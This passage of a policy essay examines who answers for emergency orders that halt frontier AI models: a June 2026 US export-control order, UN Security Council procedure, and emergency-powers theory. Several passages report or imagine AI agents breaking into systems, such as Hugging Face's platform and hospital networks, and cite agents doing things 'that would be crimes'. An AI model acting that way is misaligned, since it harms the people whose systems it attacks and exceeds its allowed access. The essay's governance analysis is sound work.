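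These arguments justify more of what happened on 12 June than of what happened afterwards. Speed can excuse a poorly explained order on a Friday night, but not the failure to publish a proper explanation in July, when the models were back online and a classifier blocked the technique. An electoral mandate is also a weak check on a decision whose grounds voters cannot see, especially when the Constitution bars the president from running again. The users abroad whom the order targeted had no vote.

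### The critics

The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the system that grew out of that action, in which the president decides in near-total secrecy which models may be released and who gets them first. It argues that nothing public would stop an administration from naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the Democrats, or from delaying a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. These examples are hypothetical, and the Center offers no evidence that either has happened, though if the framework stays secret, nobody outside could tell whether they had.

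The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would normally oppose the kind of regulation that the Center for American Progress wants, but the two object to much the same thing here. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that the administration's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. A drug company at least knows what it has to prove. In a later statement for the Cato Institute, Londoño asked whether a developer that makes a false safety claim and still gets the government's approval could be held liable for the harm. The administration can answer that published tests are easier to game, and that early access helps defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. That is an argument for keeping the test questions secret, but not the list of covered models or the rules on liability.

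The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accuses the government of repeatedly singling out one company for arbitrary rules and sanctions. It points to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which followed a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models. A White House official told Axios that the dispute was "completely unrelated" to the export controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that harder to believe when he celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

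The government soon restrained OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, too. This is some evidence against the EFF's charge of favouritism, but it also supports the Center for American Progress's charge, because it suggests that government approval was becoming routine. The administration can rebut the claim of favouritism by pointing to a general practice of approving releases, but section 3(c) did not authorize such a practice.

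### The checklist applied

Several institutions could ask questions about the order, but none was clearly the forum responsible for examining it. Lutnick's superior is the president, whose White House took part in the decision. In mid-July the House Committee on Foreign Affairs questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau that administers export controls, but this was a budget hearing, and Kessler had not signed the letter. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, had asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful. The suit might have failed anyway, because a federal appeals court held in 2021, in *State of Washington v.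 U.S. Dept. of State*, that Congress had largely barred courts from hearing challenges of this kind under the export-control statute.

It is also difficult to say whom they should have questioned, which makes this a very clear case of Bovens's problem of many hands. Lutnick signed the letter, Bessent took Jassy's call, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, joined the tense calls with Amodei. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Bessent and Cairncross and several other advisers involved in AI policy.

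The department had to tell Anthropic very little beyond the fact that it needed a license, and the company says that the only evidence it received by the night of the order was verbal. The public learned the letter's wording from a copy that Bloomberg published on 16 June. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department did that work, and named CAISI. His answers leave open whether anyone in the government had tested Amazon's findings before the order went out. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, had not reviewed the letter, because the law did not require it.

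No deadline required Lutnick to explain or reconsider the order, which applied "until further notice" and could have lasted a year. Anthropic learned of the order as it took effect. Members of Congress who wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June had to reconstruct its legal basis from public accounts and conversations with experts (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The committee got its chance to question Kessler about two weeks after Fable was back online.

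Access to the models had already been restored, but the committee did have some influence over the bureau's funding. Kessler's bureau was asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and Keith Self, a Republican from Texas, asked whether Congress should scrutinise its policies instead of funding more enforcement. Anthropic itself had got the order lifted in June, by negotiating with the department almost daily and having engineers who could build what officials wanted. A smaller developer might not have managed it, and the customers who lost the models were not part of those talks. When Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

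## How the UN Security Council answers for what it decides

The June order cut off users in every country, although only Americans had elected the government that issued it. The UN Security Council is the only existing body that can give orders that apply worldwide on behalf of all states. It has never ordered a halt to an AI model, but it has made binding decisions about other dangers since 1946. That record is the best evidence of how an international emergency body would answer for a halt order.

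### What the Council can order, and how it votes

The Council's authority rests on the UN Charter, a treaty that all 193 UN members have accepted. In Article 24, the members give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Grant and Keohane's terms this is loose delegation, since the Charter leaves the Council to decide what peace requires. Under Article 25, the members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 103 puts Charter obligations above those in any other treaty, so a government could not cite a trade agreement to refuse a Council order to shut down a model.

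The Council's coercive powers are in Chapter VII. Under Article 39, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, which mentions cutting economic relations and interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by a research group that follows the Council, notes that these are only examples and that lawyers have cited the quoted phrase as a basis for measures against digital networks. If such measures are inadequate, Article 42 allows force by air, sea or land. Whether that includes a cyber operation is disputed.

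The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and Security Council Report describes deciding whether one exists as a political judgment more than a legal one. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. In 2020 it said only that COVID-19 was "likely to endanger" them, a weaker phrase that does not trigger Chapter VII. Since the Council has found that a disease outbreak was such a threat, it could presumably find that an AI model is one too.

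Article 27 gives each of the 15 members one vote. Any nine votes are enough for a procedural decision, such as putting a subject on the agenda. A substantive decision also takes nine, but it fails if China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States votes against it. The Charter's wording seems to require all five to vote in favour. In practice they can abstain without blocking a decision, which produces results like these (the votes are invented):

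| In favour | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 (United States) | 0 | Defeated by the veto |
| 9 | 0 | 6, including the United States | Adopted |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | Fails for lack of a ninth vote |
| 9 (five permanent and four elected members) | 6 (all elected) | 0 | Adopted |

### The General Assembly

The Security Council acts on behalf of all UN members, so the General Assembly, where they all sit, is the obvious place for it to answer for its decisions. The Charter requires the Council to send the Assembly an annual report, and special reports when necessary. The Assembly can debate these reports, but it cannot annul a Council decision or remove a permanent member. The annual report has also tended to be a list of meetings and documents, and other states have complained for decades that it explains very little.

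The Assembly gave itself a better opportunity in April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine. Resolution 76/262, proposed by Liechtenstein, requires the Assembly's president to convene a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same situation. The Assembly invites the Council to send a special report at least 72 hours beforehand, and the vetoing state gets priority on the list of speakers. China and Russia were the first to face such a debate, in June 2022, after blocking new sanctions on North Korea.

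This rule does fairly well on three of the four questions in the earlier checklist, because it names a forum, gives the vetoing state an occasion to explain itself and sets a deadline. It does badly on the fourth, consequences, because the debate need not produce any decision and nobody can make the vetoing state answer a question. The debate also happens only after a veto, when the Council was unable to act. No similar debate follows when the Council adopts a resolution, even one that shuts something down.

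The Assembly can go further under a 1950 resolution called "Uniting for Peace", which lets it meet in emergency session and recommend measures to states when a veto blocks the Council. It did so in March 2022, voting 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia stayed. The Assembly also controls the UN's budget and could refuse to pay for things like inspectors, but an order that a national government carries out costs the UN almost nothing.

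### The International Court of Justice

The UN's court in The Hague has twice come close to reviewing the Council's decisions. In 1970 the Council declared South Africa's continued presence in Namibia illegal and asked the Court what this meant for other states. South Africa objected that the relevant resolutions were invalid, partly because permanent members had abstained.

In its 1971 opinion, the Court said it had no power of judicial review over UN organs. It still examined South Africa's objections, because it could not answer the Council's question without doing so. It rejected them, and in the process approved the practice on abstentions. The opinion lets judges consider whether a resolution is valid when a case depends on it, but gives nobody a right to bring a case for that purpose.

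The United States and Britain accused two Libyans of bombing Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people, and wanted Libya to hand them over. Libya replied that a 1971 treaty on crimes against aircraft, the Montreal Convention, allowed it to try the men itself. In 1992 it sued both countries at the International Court of Justice and asked for interim protection. Three days after the hearings closed, the Council adopted resolution 748 under Chapter VII, which required Libya to comply and imposed an air and arms embargo.

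The Court refused interim protection by 11 votes to 5. It reasoned that Articles 25 and 103 of the UN Charter, at first look, appeared to make Libya's duty to obey the Council override its rights under the Montreal Convention. Two states that Libya was suing had therefore helped to change the law governing the case while the judges were considering it.

In 1998, however, the Court held that it could hear Libya's claims. The Council had adopted resolutions after Libya sued, but the Court declined to dismiss the claims on that ground. It seemed possible that the Court would rule on whether resolution 748 was lawful. But Libya handed over the suspects in 1999, and the parties settled and withdrew the case in 2003. The Court has never struck down a Council decision, and nobody knows whether it would.

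Only states can be parties before the International Court of Justice, so neither the Council nor a company under a halt order could appear there. The General Assembly could vote by majority to ask the Court for an advisory opinion, and no state could veto that request. The opinion would carry weight with governments and national courts but would not itself lift the order. Even a binding judgment depends on the Council for enforcement. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the Court's judgment in favour of Nicaragua.

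### Elected members and home governments

The General Assembly elects ten of the Council's members for two-year terms. They cannot run again immediately, so the Assembly cannot punish them for a bad decision by denying them re-election when their terms end. The permanent members are not elected.

Elected members matter more as a check on the permanent five. Since the five need at least four more votes, any seven elected members can stop a resolution by voting no or abstaining. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain withdrew a draft that would have opened the way to war in Iraq. France had threatened a veto, but the sponsors had also failed to secure nine votes despite weeks of pressure on undecided members such as Chile and Mexico. The elected members had denied the invasion the Council's approval but could not prevent it, and it began days later.

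Each ambassador also answers to a government at home. This is the strongest accountability in the system, because a foreign minister can change an ambassador's instructions during a meeting or recall the ambassador the next day. In a democracy, parliament can question the minister. But a British minister answers only for Britain's vote. No one answers for the Council as a whole, and a minister who dislikes the result can blame the compromises that other members demanded. Much of the bargaining happens in closed consultations, so parliament may not be able to check that excuse.

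### Rules for every country

The Council used to deal mainly with particular conflicts. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which targeted no single country. It ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. Some of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only a handful of states had ratified. The resolution has no end date.

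Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004. It requires all states to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors, and to control the materials used to make them. Both resolutions set up committees, and states report to them on what they have done. So in these cases it is mostly the states that answer to the Council. The 1540 committee was supposed to last two years at most, but the Council has kept extending it, currently until 2032.

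Before the vote on resolution 1540, Pakistan, then an elected member, objected that a body of 15 states should not write laws for the rest of the world. India, which was not on the Council, made a similar complaint. States normally become subject to a new rule by ratifying a treaty, after negotiations in which they can ask for changes or decline to join. Resolution 1540 required them to change their criminal law on the agreement of as few as nine governments. Its supporters argued that the matter was too urgent for a treaty, which would have taken years and left out the states that mattered most. Investigators had just uncovered a network that sold Pakistani nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Pakistan eventually voted for the resolution.

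The objection came up again in 2024, when Egypt warned the Council during a debate on cyber threats against acting as "a legislative body", according to Security Council Report. A year later Morocco suggested that the Council consider something like resolution 1540 for AI held by non-state actors. This may be the most likely form for a binding Council decision on AI, because the permanent members could restrict terrorists and criminals without restricting themselves. Depending on how the Council defined a non-state actor, the decision might also apply to small companies and volunteers who publish model weights, most of whom live in countries with no seat on the Council.

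### What the Council has done about AI

The Council has held meetings on AI but has not come close to issuing an order. Britain convened the first formal meeting in July 2023, where China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it for censorship, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The United States called the next one in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. In September 2025 South Korea held the first open debate on AI, where states outside the Council could also speak.

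By then the United States had changed its position, and its representative said in the debate that it would "totally reject" centralized control of AI by international bodies, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Poland's president wanted the Council to take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict and to enforce them. Russia considered the Council the wrong place for the subject because other UN bodies were already working on it, according to an analysis of the debate by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

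The Council's documents are cautious, as these divisions would suggest. By March 2026 it had adopted only one text devoted to technology, a presidential statement from October 2024 on scientific developments in general. Presidential statements need the consent of all 15 members and are not binding. Security Council Report compared the final version with earlier drafts and found that members had removed the practical parts, including a request that the Secretary-General cover scientific advances in reports on particular conflicts. They had even removed a reference to anticipating the effects of science, though they left in a promise to take those effects into account.

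On 31 December 2025, four Council members issued a statement on AI. Slovenia, whose term ended that day, had drafted it, and Denmark, France and Greece joined. They recalled the Council's responsibility for peace, said that the use of AI must comply with international law and promised to keep following the subject. They took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center considers this vagueness useful because it lets interested members monitor AI without a fight over jurisdiction. Even so, only four members signed, fewer than half the nine votes a resolution needs, and France was the only permanent member among them.

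The Council returned to AI several times in 2026, including an informal dialogue on 2 September about using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts and the meeting on loss of control three weeks later. At the latter, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told ambassadors that AI agents had done things over the summer "that would be crimes if committed by a human" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of a "quest for digital hegemony" and wanted technology companies to submit to legal regulation and oversight by the public (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*).

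A new informal group of experts on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Latvia, which set up the group with Greece, led an open debate on technological change six days later. At the debate, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with "credible and independent oversight", Xinhua reported. But Latvia's ambassador had already said that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI, a task she left to the General Assembly (Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*).

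### A draft resolution to shut down a model

Suppose agents running on a new American model break into hospital networks in six countries. The developer says it has fixed the problem, but France doubts this and circulates a draft resolution. The draft would declare a threat to the peace and order the United States to have the model shut down within 48 hours.

The finding would be easy to justify in law but hard to support with evidence. In a similar but smaller incident, OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions over five days when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the platform's timeline, which Stanciuc cites. But in the imagined case, the most important evidence would be on the developer's servers in the United States, and the Council has no laboratory that could test the model. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware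 but Unwired* lists the lack of technical expertise among the Council's main weaknesses and notes that members have barely worked out how AI relates to Article 39. A more careful draft might use Article 40, which provides for provisional measures, and call for a suspension while experts examine the model.

Article 41 of the UN Charter would probably cover the shutdown itself. The measures it lists include interrupting means of communication, and a model reaches its users over communication networks. The list is open-ended in any case.

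When the draft comes to a vote, by far the most likely outcome is that fourteen members vote in favour and the United States vetoes it. Michael Kratsios told the Council in September that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. A Council order to shut down an American product would be close to the worst case he had in mind.

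Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council decisions on its peaceful settlement, mainly those under Chapter VI. The rule does not cover enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so the United States could vote on an enforcement order about its own company. France could rewrite its draft as a Chapter VI recommendation and demand that the United States abstain. The United States could reply that this is a "situation" and not a "dispute", an argument that members have often used to get around the rule. Even if it did abstain, the resolution would only recommend a shutdown. The Namibia opinion offers some support for the view that the Council can bind states outside Chapter VII, but an order relying on that view would give the United States a respectable legal reason to ignore it.

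After the veto, the General Assembly would have to meet within ten working days. The American ambassador could explain that the developer had fixed the problem, and other states could ask for the test results. The model would be running throughout. Two weeks is a long time, since the whole US order against Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days.

The draft could still pass if the United States abstained, perhaps because the president wanted the model offline but preferred to share the blame. The United States would then have to carry out the order under its own law. The UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the president enforce Article 41 measures by restricting communications and economic relations between the United States and foreign countries. This would help cut off foreign users, as the Commerce Department did in June. The Act fits less well with a model that an American company runs for American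 customers, so the president might need another law for that. Other governments would have to stop any copies on their own territory. Checking this would be difficult, and Bengio told the Council in 2025 that countries that do not trust each other need new technology to verify agreements on AI (United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*).

Reversing the order could be harder than adopting it. Unless the resolution set an end date, lifting the order would take another resolution, which any permanent member could veto. China, for example, could keep a leading American model offline long after the other 14 members were satisfied that it was safe. In the 1990s, the United States and Britain could use the same power to keep sanctions on Iraq in place, although France and Russia wanted to ease them.

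The developer would have few ways to challenge the order. It could not go to the International Court of Justice, and its own government would be an unconvincing ally because it could have vetoed the resolution. The developer could sue in an American court over how the government carried out the order, much as the Saudi businessman Kadi challenged how the EU applied a UN sanctions list. The hospitals that used the model would have even fewer options.

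If the company were Chinese, China would cast the veto and the rest would be similar. In practice, though, an order to the company would not stop copies abroad, because Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models. Some users would also have good reasons to keep their copies. Hugging Face's co-founder told the Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked the platform, it defended itself with a Chinese model because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

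### Whether the great powers are a good enough check

The best argument for the veto is that it keeps the Council from giving orders it cannot enforce. The United States and China host the companies that build nearly all frontier models, and short of war, no one can switch off a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia if the government there objects. If other states could outvote these two countries, they would ignore the resulting resolutions, and governments might then take the Council less seriously on other matters. The founders of the UN accepted the veto in 1945 for much the same reason.

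The veto also protects against bad halt orders. A resolution would need the consent of five governments that distrust each other, plus at least four more votes. A plan to use the Council to weaken a commercial rival would probably fail under those rules, whereas one cabinet secretary could halt two models in June after a day of phone calls. The permanent members are also accountable. American voters, for example, can remove a president whose ambassador let a foreign majority shut down a model they relied on, or blocked action before a disaster.

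But this only restrains the Council when it acts. If a dangerous model belongs to a company in one of the five countries, that country's government can block any order for a bad reason or for none, and the people in danger abroad can't vote it out. A permanent member doesn't have to ask for an explanation before using its veto or give one afterwards. Voters in China and Russia also can't punish misuse of the veto, because neither country has competitive national elections.

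The protection is also uneven. The great powers are a workable check on rash orders against themselves, but a poor one on orders they all favour against others. If the model in the example had come from a company in South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, the same draft might well have passed, because neither government has a veto. When the five permanent members agree, as they did on resolution 1373, the remaining forums can do very little. The Assembly doesn't automatically debate adopted resolutions, the Court may never get a case, and the elected members can block a text only if seven of them refuse to vote for it.

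In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. More than a hundred states have backed the idea, but China, Russia and the United States have not. A similar pledge could cover votes on a member's own AI companies. A binding limit would require amending the Charter, and under Article 108 an amendment takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it.

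## Emergency powers: who declares the emergency and how it ends

Resolution 1373 has no end date, and the US order of 12 June 2026 applied "until further notice". Both were responses to problems officials considered urgent, and neither included a way to decide that the emergency was over.

An emergency power is the authority to depart temporarily from ordinary procedure because of urgency. The European Commission is not using an emergency power when it restricts a model by following the steps in the AI Act, even if the result is drastic, because those steps are the ordinary procedure. An emergency prompted resolution 1373, but the duties it imposes do not fit the definition because they are not temporary. A situation is urgent when the ordinary procedure would take longer than the danger allows, so a grave danger is not enough by itself. If a government expects a model to become dangerous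 in two years, the situation is not urgent, because the government has time to pass a law.

The June order barely fits the definition. The Commerce Department skipped the public process for changing export rules, and officials said they had no time for it. But the order was temporary only because the department chose to lift it.

### Five views of who should decide

In 1922 the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party eleven years later, wrote, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He reasoned that people write legal rules for normal conditions, and that nobody can list every future emergency or what each will require. Someone therefore has to decide, without a rule to follow, whether an emergency exists and what to do about it. Schmitt concluded that this person, not the constitution, holds ultimate power in the state.

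His conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, though the premises are plausible for AI, since no legislator could have described the Fable jailbreak in advance. Someone has to decide, but one person doesn't have to decide everything, alone and without later correction. One institution can declare the emergency, another can act and a third can end it. The political theorist Nomi Lazar adds, in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, that even the most extreme emergency powers never leave a state entirely subject to one person's will, because law is only one of several constraints on power.

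The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule accept much of Schmitt's description in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), but not his politics. They argue that only the executive has the information and speed that a crisis demands. Legislators and judges know this, so they defer, and the statutes meant to constrain a president in a crisis hardly constrain him. They argue that politics restrains presidents instead, because presidents need public support and have to convince people that they are acting in good faith.

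The events of June fit this view well, because Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, not through a court or Congress. But political restraint depends on information, much of which officials disclose only because the law requires it.

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks that law can govern throughout an emergency. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that the rule of law includes principles as well as detailed rules, which might not cover an emergency. The principles are that officials need legal authority, must give reasons, and must let someone independent examine those reasons. A special tribunal could apply these principles quickly and to secret evidence, so he thinks legal controls should be redesigned for an emergency rather than suspended. He also warns against "grey holes", arrangements that look like legal control but restrain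 nobody. He considers these worse than open lawlessness because they make lawlessness seem respectable.

Frightened judges, however, are quite likely to produce grey holes. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the order that excluded Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman feared that judges would extend the precedent after another terrorist attack. The Court did not disown the decision until 2018.

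Gross (2003) argues in *Chaos and Rules* that governments facing a catastrophe will do what they think necessary, whatever the law permits. If judges stretch the law to approve it, the precedent remains after the crisis and people get used to the new powers. Gross would therefore leave the law unchanged. An official who sees no lawful way to prevent a disaster should break the law openly, explain why, and risk punishment if the public does not ratify the act afterwards. Since the official cannot know in advance how the public will respond, breaking the law remains risky.

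Under this model, Lutnick would have said on 12 June that he had no clear authority to halt Fable, and would have asked Congress to approve what he had done. That would have been more candid than citing a regulation that fitted the order badly. But a company has little reason to obey an order that the official admits is unlawful. Ackerman objects more broadly that once officials treat lawlessness as a virtue, they have a reason to keep the public frightened, because a frightened public will ratify almost anything.

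*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) draws from the Roman Republic the rule that whoever declares an emergency should not exercise emergency powers. In a crisis, the Roman Senate could propose that the two consuls, the ordinary heads of government, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had a strong incentive to resist unless the need was real. The dictator served for at most six months, could not renew the term, and depended on the Senate for money. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom outstayed his term.

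Schmitt (1926) notes in *Dictatorship* that the Roman dictatorship fell out of use after 202 BC. In 82 BC a special law made Sulla dictator for an indefinite period, and by 44 BC Julius Caesar held the title for life. The old limits apparently worked only as long as the men who took turns in office wanted them to. Ackerman also doubts that a modern democracy should replace its leader just when a crisis begins, since a country with a leader like Churchill should keep him.

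A state can keep the body that directs the emergency response and have a different body declare the emergency. Few states do this for AI. In June the Commerce Department both identified the danger and issued the order, and the UN Security Council also does both. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *WHO decides on the exception?*, describe an "emergency trap" in which an international body that can both define emergencies and direct the response faces fewer obstacles to treating the next problem as an emergency.

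### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mainly about detaining suspects without the usual evidence. He expected terrorist attacks to recur, and he wanted governments to be able to reassure the public without making each round of emergency measures permanent. Under his scheme, the executive may act alone for at most a week if the legislature is in session, or two weeks if it is not. The emergency then lapses unless a majority of legislators approves it, and each later extension needs a larger majority.

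Suppose the government suspends a frontier model on 1 March, and that the legislature is a single chamber of 435 members, the size of the US House of Representatives. If every member votes, the scheme works like this:

| Stage | Votes needed | How long the suspension can last | Members who can end it by withholding support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive alone | None | To 8 March | None |
| First vote | 218 (simple majority) | Two months, to 8 May | 218 |
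| Second vote | 261 (60 percent) | Two months, to 8 July | 175 |
| Third vote | 305 (70 percent) | Two months, to 8 September | 131 |
| Fourth and later votes | 348 (80 percent) | Two months each time | 88 |

Ackerman would allow the first period to run for three months, which would make the later dates a month later. If 300 members support the suspension throughout, it passes easily in March and May but fails in July, when it needs 305 votes.

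Ackerman wants the voting threshold to rise with successive renewals because he thinks a bare majority might renew an emergency forever, especially if the governing party finds it useful at elections. Rising thresholds let smaller and smaller minorities block renewal. They also help legislators who have doubts but fear looking weak, since they can vote for the emergency twice and then vote against extending it again. An executive that knows it will need the opposition's votes in four months has a reason to use its powers mildly now.

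Under this scheme, the June order would have needed a vote by 19 June if Congress was in session, or by 26 June if not. The administration would have had to present its evidence to legislators within a week or two, and they might well have approved the order. Instead, the first public questioning of a Commerce official took place in mid-July.

The scheme is more vulnerable to pressure from companies than from terrorism suspects. After six months, a developer that wants its model back needs to win over only 88 members, and a rich company may have an office or data centre in that many members' districts. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object more broadly to the trend of setting the Constitution aside in times of peril. Ackerman himself thinks that no legal structure can protect civil liberties if attacks become too frequent, and that his proposal suits societies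 where they remain exceptional.

### Fifty years of the National Emergencies Act

Congress set a much weaker rule in the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president declares an emergency by proclamation, notifies Congress, and names the laws that supply the extra powers. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). The Act does not define an emergency, and the same person declares it, uses the powers and decides whether to renew them. The Roman rule was meant to prevent that arrangement.

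The United States had 48 national emergencies in force in early 2026, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. President Trump declared another on 27 August to keep foreign equipment that could be used for sabotage out of the power grid (Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент*). The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. In September, Trump renewed the emergency over the 2001 attacks for the 25th year in a row, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official in the years after the attacks, wrote of the related sanctions that nobody had decided to make them permanent, but "it became permanent anyway".

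Most older emergencies did end, but the yearly deadline almost never ended one by itself. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 33 declarations from November 1979 to 14 September 2001. Nine were still in force in June 2026. Presidents had revoked 22, sometimes while replacing them with a broader one. One had expired, and the status of another was unclear. The expiry, in 2013, made no practical difference because President Obama had declared a new emergency covering the same property a year earlier.

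Six of the 33 concern export controls, the branch of law behind the June order. Congress repeatedly let the export-control statute lapse, and presidents kept the rules in force by declaring emergencies. Congress passed a permanent statute in 2018, but President Trump renewed the 2001 export-control emergency again in August 2025.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not use such votes to overrule the executive. The president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the override failed. If all 435 House members vote, 146 can sustain a veto and keep an emergency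 in place. Under Ackerman's scheme, 88 members voting against an extension would eventually be enough to end one.

Even getting a vote can be difficult. The Act gives members a fast-track procedure, but in September 2025 House leaders won a 213 to 211 vote to suspend it for Trump's tariff emergencies until 31 January (Roll Call's *House Rules Committee moves to protect Trump's tariffs from congressional disapproval* (2026)). On 10 February they tried to extend the suspension to the end of July and lost 214 to 217. Thomas Massie, a Republican opponent, complained that the measure "literally says a day is not a day", since it would have stopped the Act's deadline from running (Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026)). The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, 68 votes short of the two-thirds needed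 to override a veto (FreightWaves' *House votes to overturn Trump's tariffs on imports from Canada* (2026)).

Congress has succeeded in ending an emergency when the president did not resist. In April 2023 it passed a one-sentence law ending the COVID-19 national emergency, and President Biden signed it. The law is reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*.

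### What the tariff ruling changed

The U.S. Supreme Court ended the tariffs before the dispute over Canada could reach a veto. President Trump had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six of the nine justices held that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts noted that no president had used the law that way in half a century.

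Three of the six went further, arguing that Congress must speak clearly before a court will find that it has handed over a power of great economic and political importance, even in an emergency law. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough, so the broader principle is not binding. It could still matter to a developer, because officials have also recently read an older statute as giving them power over access to an AI model.

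The ruling was a defeat for a president in an area where courts often defer, and it counts against Posner and Vermeule. But it came more than a year after the first tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their rulings, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court decided. A halt order could do all its damage in that time. The Court also decided only what the president may do in an emergency, not whether drug trafficking and trade deficits were emergencies.

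The same reasoning would not necessarily defeat a halt order. The 1977 law expressly lets a president "block" or "prohibit" transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest, which is closer to cutting off foreign users than to collecting a tax. Developers would probably cite the law's exemption for informational materials, which helped TikTok defeat a ban in 2020.

Trump replaced the tariffs almost immediately, using a trade law that limits them to 150 days. That limit did not return the decision to Congress. When the 150 days ran out in July, he imposed new tariffs under a different law with no such limit, on countries that account for 99.4 percent of US trade (Richardson (2026), in *July 26, 2026*). An official denied that the aim was to recreate the old system.

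Justice Gorsuch described a "retrieval problem", in which Congress can give a president power by simple majority but may need a two-thirds majority to take it back. *Congress has more power than it thinks* replies that Congress has other ways to resist, even against a threatened veto. In November the law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver proposed short expiry dates, approval by Congress and closer review by courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers*. Their proposal resembles the early steps of Ackerman's. Some AI bills also include sunset clauses.

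### Whether checks survived the pandemic

The American record mostly concerns one powerful office, the presidency. *The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) tested the theory of an unrestrained executive more widely, by surveying how over a hundred countries made decisions in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Many legislatures supervised the response or passed new laws for it, courts intervened, and regional governments resisted the central government. Schmitt's followers would have expected courts and legislatures to be passive almost everywhere. Ginsburg and Versteeg conclude that emergency government was closer to the ideal of checks and balances than to Schmitt's account.

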